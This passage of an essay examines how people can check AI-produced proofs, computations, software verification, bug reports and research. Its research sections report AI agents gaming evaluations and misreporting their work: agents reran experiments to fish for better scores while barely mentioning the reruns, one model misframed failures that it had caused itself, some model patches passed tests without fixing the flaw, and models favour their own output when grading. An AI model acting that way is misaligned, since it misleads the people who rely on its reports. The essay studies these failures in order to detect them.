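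In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman believes claims that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He says he doesn't know that a result is true until he has studied it and convinced himself. He borrows an example from another mathematician, David Bessis: trying and failing to imagine a straight line that crosses a circle at three points shows you why it can't happen. A Lean certificate would establish the same fact without giving you that experience.

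"Authority" is a slightly misleading word for this, because a person who doubts a certificate can rerun the check, use a different checker or write a new one, while a person who doubts an eminent mathematician can usually only ask another. Sutherland and DeDeo, for example, compiled the Riemann code themselves, so they had to trust their hardware and a few programs but not Alpöge or Claude. Ordinary mathematics also involves trust. De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge that mathematicians rely on one another for results outside their own fields. The change is therefore small for most readers. Specialists lose more, because at least some of them would previously have understood the argument.

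In *Can AI truly prove anything?* (2026), Stepan Nesterov discusses what counts as a proof. David Hilbert defined a proof about a century ago as a list of formal statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. By that definition, Alpöge's code is much closer to a proof than an ordinary journal article is. Nesterov says that mathematicians boasted of Hilbert's absolute standard but, as far as he knows, never submitted an article that met it. He also notes that people already use chess programs whose strategies nobody can explain.

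In *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics* (2026), Fenner Tanswell and Ásgeir Berg argue that people can't be confident that language models will keep working as expected, however reliable the models become. This is a good reason for caution about using AI to review written proofs, as readers did with Masullo's draft. It applies much less to Lean, whose kernel follows fixed rules that people can inspect, so a model that behaves unexpectedly may fail to find a proof but can't make a bad one valid.

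The best argument for understanding is that proofs should provide usable ideas. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis recalls an unpublished paper of his in which the real innovation was the language that made the theorem possible. Other mathematicians used that language in a 700-page book, and he used one of the definitions to solve a classical problem. A theorem without usable ideas would have contributed much less. Bastounis and colleagues quote a declaration in which 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, likewise describe solving problems as a proxy for "conceptual understanding and insight".

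Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, says that if mathematicians understood the new ideas in OpenAI's October results, they could use them for many new things, some of them practical. He sees this as a reason to keep human understanding central, unless people are happy to leave understanding and applying the ideas to AI systems too. This argument doesn't cast doubt on the theorems or imply that they are worthless.

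For now, many specialists accept a result before studying it. Henry Yuen had left a problem about quantum parallel repetition open in 2016. When OpenAI produced a proof, he wrote in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that he presumed it was correct, partly because it supposedly came with a Lean version, but he would need time to digest it. He could see that it started from his paper and went beyond the limits of his method.

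The Riemann proof will take longer, because nobody has a readable version to start from. If someone writes one, perhaps with an AI system's help, the question Bastounis and colleagues raised about Navier–Stokes will come up again. Lean has established that the hypothesis is true, but that won't show that the readable explanation is right. Bastounis and colleagues warn that if mathematicians accepted a wrong explanation because a Lean proof seemed to support it, they would misunderstand why the theorem is true.

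## Case reports: software, computations and empirical claims

Outside mathematics, disputes about what a program computed are the most like disputes over a proof, because fixed rules determine every step. People often pay companies to train or run neural networks. The provider could train the model for less time than it claims, or hide a backdoor in it, and the customer usually can't afford to repeat the work.

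### Finding the step where two computations part

In refereed delegation, the customer gives the same job to two or more providers. If their results differ, a referee, who may be the customer, finds the first step on which they disagree and runs only that step. Ran Canetti and colleagues described this version of the halving method for ordinary programs in 2013. It is reliable as long as at least one provider is honest, whereas a majority vote requires most of them to be.

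Some blockchain systems use the same idea. An optimistic rollup processes transactions away from the main blockchain and posts the results there, where they stand unless someone challenges them in time. The rollup is meant to spare the main chain from rerunning every transaction, so when a result is challenged, a program on that chain acts as the referee and checks only the disputed step. BoLD is one protocol for such challenges.

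Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, adapted refereed delegation to machine learning. Training a language model takes a long series of steps, each of which adjusts the model's parameters. The providers save copies of the model along the way and compute a hash of each, a short fingerprint that changes if the copy changes. A dispute over a run of 8,000 steps, with 20 saved copies, would go as follows:

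1. The referee compares the fingerprints and finds the first interval of 400 steps that the providers begin in agreement and end in disagreement.
2. The providers rerun that interval and save 20 new copies, which narrows the dispute to 20 steps. Another round narrows it to one.
3. That training step consists of many operations, such as multiplying two matrices. The providers send a fingerprint of each operation, and the referee finds the first one where they had the same inputs but got different outputs.
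4. The referee runs that operation and sees who is wrong.

The providers rerun only about 5 per cent of the training, and the referee needs roughly a hundredth of the computing power used to run the model.

This works only if honest providers always get identical results, which they often don't on different hardware. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions matters. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If the machine adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Arun and colleagues wrote software that fixes the order. It made training and running a small Llama model about 60 per cent slower, so two providers together would use about 3.2 times the computing time of one ordinary run, before any dispute.

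If every provider is dishonest, the referee exposes all but one and accepts the remaining provider's wrong result. If they all return the same wrong result, the referee has no dispute to settle.

A cryptographic proof avoids the need for a second provider. In early 2025, Arun and colleagues estimated that producing one takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the program. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a newer system in which a company commits to a model and proves that this model produced each response. A user could tell if a routing service had secretly substituted another model.

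Both methods establish that a particular model produced a particular output, not that the output is true. If a model outputs "The bridge passed its last inspection," two honest providers will both return that sentence even if the bridge failed. The referee can check only arithmetic inside the model, so someone who doubts the sentence needs the inspection report.

### What Claude proved about 123 libraries

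People who rely on a program usually want to know whether it behaves as it should, not just whether a computer ran it correctly. In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) notes that such proofs used to take years of expert work. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

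The project began with existing fuzz tests. Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project does this for open-source libraries, using small test programs that pass each input to part of a library. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved that 239 of these test programs exit normally on every input under 64 MB, without crashing, misusing memory or failing an assertion (a condition the program tests as it runs). There are more than $2^{500{,}000{,}000}$ such inputs, so fuzzing could never cover them all. The proofs took a few weeks to produce and were checked by the kernel of Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean.

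The guarantee has limits in several directions:

| What the proofs cover | What they leave out |
|---|---|
| Code that the 239 test programs can reach | Functions that those programs never call |
| Inputs under 64 MB | Larger inputs |
| Crashes, memory errors and failed assertions | Wrong results that trigger none of these |
| Programs with a single thread | Faults that arise when several threads interact |
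| A mathematical model of a RISC-V processor, Linux and a fixed amount of memory | Other processors, and any mistake in the model |

The third row matters most to someone who asks whether a library is correct. A library that unpacks compressed files could satisfy the specification by returning an empty file every time, unless the test checks the contents. A website that shows one customer another customer's invoices may never crash. Programmers call such faults logic bugs. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. To prove that a program has no logic bugs, someone first has to write down the rules it should follow, which are often only implicit. "Does not crash" is a convenient property because it means the same for every library.

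Claude proved these properties of the compiled code, the instructions that the processor runs. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) considers this a real improvement, because a fault in the compiler can no longer invalidate the proof. But people still have to trust the models of the processor and of Linux. Keles wants people to stop using the phrase "formally verified software" and instead name the properties they have proved. RISC-V is much less common than x86, which most servers and PCs use. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) presents what he believes is the first published proof to cover a complete x86 program running on Linux.

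SP1 Hypercube is a system that produces cryptographic proofs that a program ran correctly. According to the Ethereum Foundation, formal verification had established strong security properties for parts of it, but people later found gaps beyond its known limitations.

Trying to write a proof can still reveal faults that reading misses. Category Labs reports that verifying parts of the Monad blockchain uncovered bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 had overlooked. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss an Anthropic engineer who asked a model to formalise some of the company's code and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. They call this an excellent way to find bugs, but say it doesn't yet show whether the code is correct. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in saying that specifications need experts. But the 123-library proofs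 support their view, since Rocq can check a billion lines of proof but can't determine whether "exits normally" is all that a library's users need.

A dispute about these proofs would therefore be about the specification or the model of the machine. Some objections would be easy to test. For example, if a real RISC-V computer crashed on a 10 MB input that the proof covers, either the model or that computer would be faulty.

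### Bug reports, patches and tests

A bug report is easier to settle than a claim of correctness, because it can include an input that makes the program fail. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) describes 372 AI-written reports that pancake received of security flaws in radare2, a program-analysis tool he maintains alone. Each came with instructions for reproducing the flaw, so he could test all of them, and he found no false alarms.

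It is harder to establish how serious a flaw is than whether it exists. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that security firms, and in a few cases its own staff, had assessed 1,752 suspected flaws that its Mythos Preview model rated as high or critical in severity. They confirmed that 1,587 were real but agreed with the rating for only 1,094. They judged the other 493, nearly a third of the real flaws, to be less serious. Running the program shows that a bug exists, but its severity depends on who uses the program, what an attacker could gain and how bad that would be.

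Patches are also hard to check, because a patch has to stop every way of exploiting the flaw without breaking anything else. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to fix six serious vulnerabilities. Few of the patches fully succeeded. Some added fragile code that passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place, so passing the available tests is weak evidence that a security flaw is gone. The researchers varied how accurate and complete the models' information was, so the overall success rate doesn't predict how the models would do with good instructions, and newer models may do better.

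Tests can also reject correct work. SWE-bench Verified was for some time the standard measure of AI programming ability. It gives a model a problem reported in a real open-source project, then runs tests on the model's solution. In February 2026 OpenAI said that the benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. A test can do this if it requires, say, an error message with exact wording that isn't in the problem description.

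Faulty tests account for a larger share of failures as models improve. If 100 of 1,000 problems have tests that reject every correct solution, a model that solves 600 of the 1,000 will fail the tests on about 460, and about 60 of those failures, or 13 per cent, will be correct solutions. A model that solves 950 will fail on about 145, and about 95 of those failures, or two-thirds, will be correct solutions.

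Anyone can rerun a test and get the same result, so the remaining dispute is whether the test matches the task's requirements. Someone has to compare the test with the problem description, which may be ambiguous. Debate could work well here, since a critic can point to the line of the test that checks for something that isn't in the description.

### Research that people grade by hand

Research has no set of tests that an answer must pass, so Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, graded models' work by hand. It gave them tasks that its staff do regularly, including planning research projects and designing graphics, and scored the results against the criteria it uses for employees. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra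 65 per cent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Automatic grading therefore did not show a difference that was obvious to the people who would use the work.

The models also preferred their own output to better human work. This is a problem for any procedure in which a model judges a dispute about its own answer or is criticised by a copy of itself. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, who found that greater capability didn't reduce models' preference for their own output and could increase it.

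*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models in an earlier round of the trial. Astra limited the length of their output so severely that 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A judge who checked the 22 per cent figure would have found it correct, because Astra's mistake was in how it interpreted the figure. A critic would have to suspect the output limit to expose this mistake, and the judge could then repeat the experiment with a higher limit.

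Epoch also tested whether AI agents could invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that the agents hadn't seen. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report that GPT-5.6 Sol achieved at most 15 per cent of the paper's improvement after adjusting for its method being slower, and that Fable 5 achieved none. Both agents reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score. If scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs of a useless method will on average score about 1.5 points above the method's true mean. Fable 5's report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them.

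Owen and Bye caught this by reading the transcripts, in which Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". As in the example of the 200 subgroups, the final reports were not literally false, so finding the problem required a record of every run. Epoch had that record because it controlled the computers, but readers of ordinary research papers seldom do. Even with the record, the researchers had to check every result themselves.

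### Observations that the judge can't repeat

All of these experiments took place on computers, so a doubtful judge with enough computing power could run them again. Most empirical claims, however, are about patients, animals, markets or the weather. If an AI system argues from a medical trial that a drug prevents relapses, the judge can recompute the averages and confirm that the analysis followed its published plan. If a rival objects that the system left out 12 patients, the judge can look them up. But eventually the argument reaches an entry such as "patient 88, no relapse by week 20", which the judge can't check because there are no further records and no way to go back and observe the patient.

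The entry is less likely to be mistaken or fraudulent if a second doctor also examined the patient, or if the clinic's computer has a dated log that nobody could have altered later, though this evidence also consists of records that someone made. Debate can help find a record that contradicts the entry, but it can't produce an observation that nobody made.

Repeating a trial, unlike repeating a computation, produces new observations. Arun and colleagues could make honest providers agree to the last digit by fixing the order of additions, but nobody can make two groups of patients respond identically. If a trial only just reached the usual 5 per cent level of significance, and the drug's true effect equals the measured one, an identical new trial has only about an even chance of reaching that level again. Two honest teams can therefore reach opposite verdicts, and a referee looking for the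 first wrong step might find none.

For this reason, experiments on factual disputes usually use experts' answers as the correct ones, as the trial of debates about COVID-19 did. Such a trial measures whether debate moves people towards expert opinion. That is useful when the experts are right, but not when they disagree about what the observations show.

### Forecasts and values

The observation that would settle a dispute about a forecast doesn't exist yet. When the Epoch researcher Anson Ho first tried to automate his own job, the AI failed every task, but he forecast that this would change by the end of the decade, according to Hong and colleagues. One reader asked whether he had extrapolated from earlier results or relied on something else. The answer would show the reader which data to check. But two people can agree on every past result and still disagree about whether progress will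 continue at the same rate, and existing data can't settle that disagreement. Even the outcome may not settle who reasoned better, because an event that someone gave a 20 per cent chance should still happen one time in five. Only a long series of forecasts shows whether a person's probabilities are reliable.

People can also agree about the facts and the likely consequences but want different things. The security policy of radare2 calls for publishing and fixing any known flaw within 24 hours. Publication lets users know about the flaw, but it also makes the flaw easier for attackers to find. A maintainer with 372 reports and no staff might prefer to keep the flaws private until the fixes are ready. Retesting the reports wouldn't decide between these policies, because nobody disputes that the flaws are real.

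Supporters of debate have a good reply, which is that it can still reduce such a dispute to the judgement on which it turns. Let $p$ be the chance that attackers discover a flaw by themselves during the delay. Let $A$ be the harm if they do, and $B$ the harm if the maintainer publishes at once and attackers learn of the flaw that way. On average, publishing at once does less harm if

$$pA > B.$$

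If both sides agree that $B$ is about a quarter of $A$, the judge can choose the policy by deciding only whether $p$ is above 25 per cent. If one side thinks $p$ is 40 per cent and the other thinks it is 70, they no longer need to argue about it, because publishing is the better choice at either figure. If their figures are 10 and 40 per cent, they know which forecast to examine, and evidence about how quickly attackers found similar flaws might bring them closer.

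If the disagreement is about $A$ and $B$, some of it may also be factual, such as how many users install updates within a day. The rest is about how to weigh harm to people who update promptly against harm to people who don't. A maintainer who is deciding for the project can answer that question, which ends the dispute for practical purposes. Irving and his coauthors designed debate for this situation. In their holiday example, the person who asked is the only authority on what makes a good holiday.

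Two people with different values, however, can sincerely give different answers to the final question. One may even reject the inequality, on the grounds that users have a right to know about flaws in software they depend on, whether or not secrecy would do less harm. Debate can expose this disagreement and resolve the factual disputes around it, but the two would then have to compromise, vote or leave the decision to someone they both accept.
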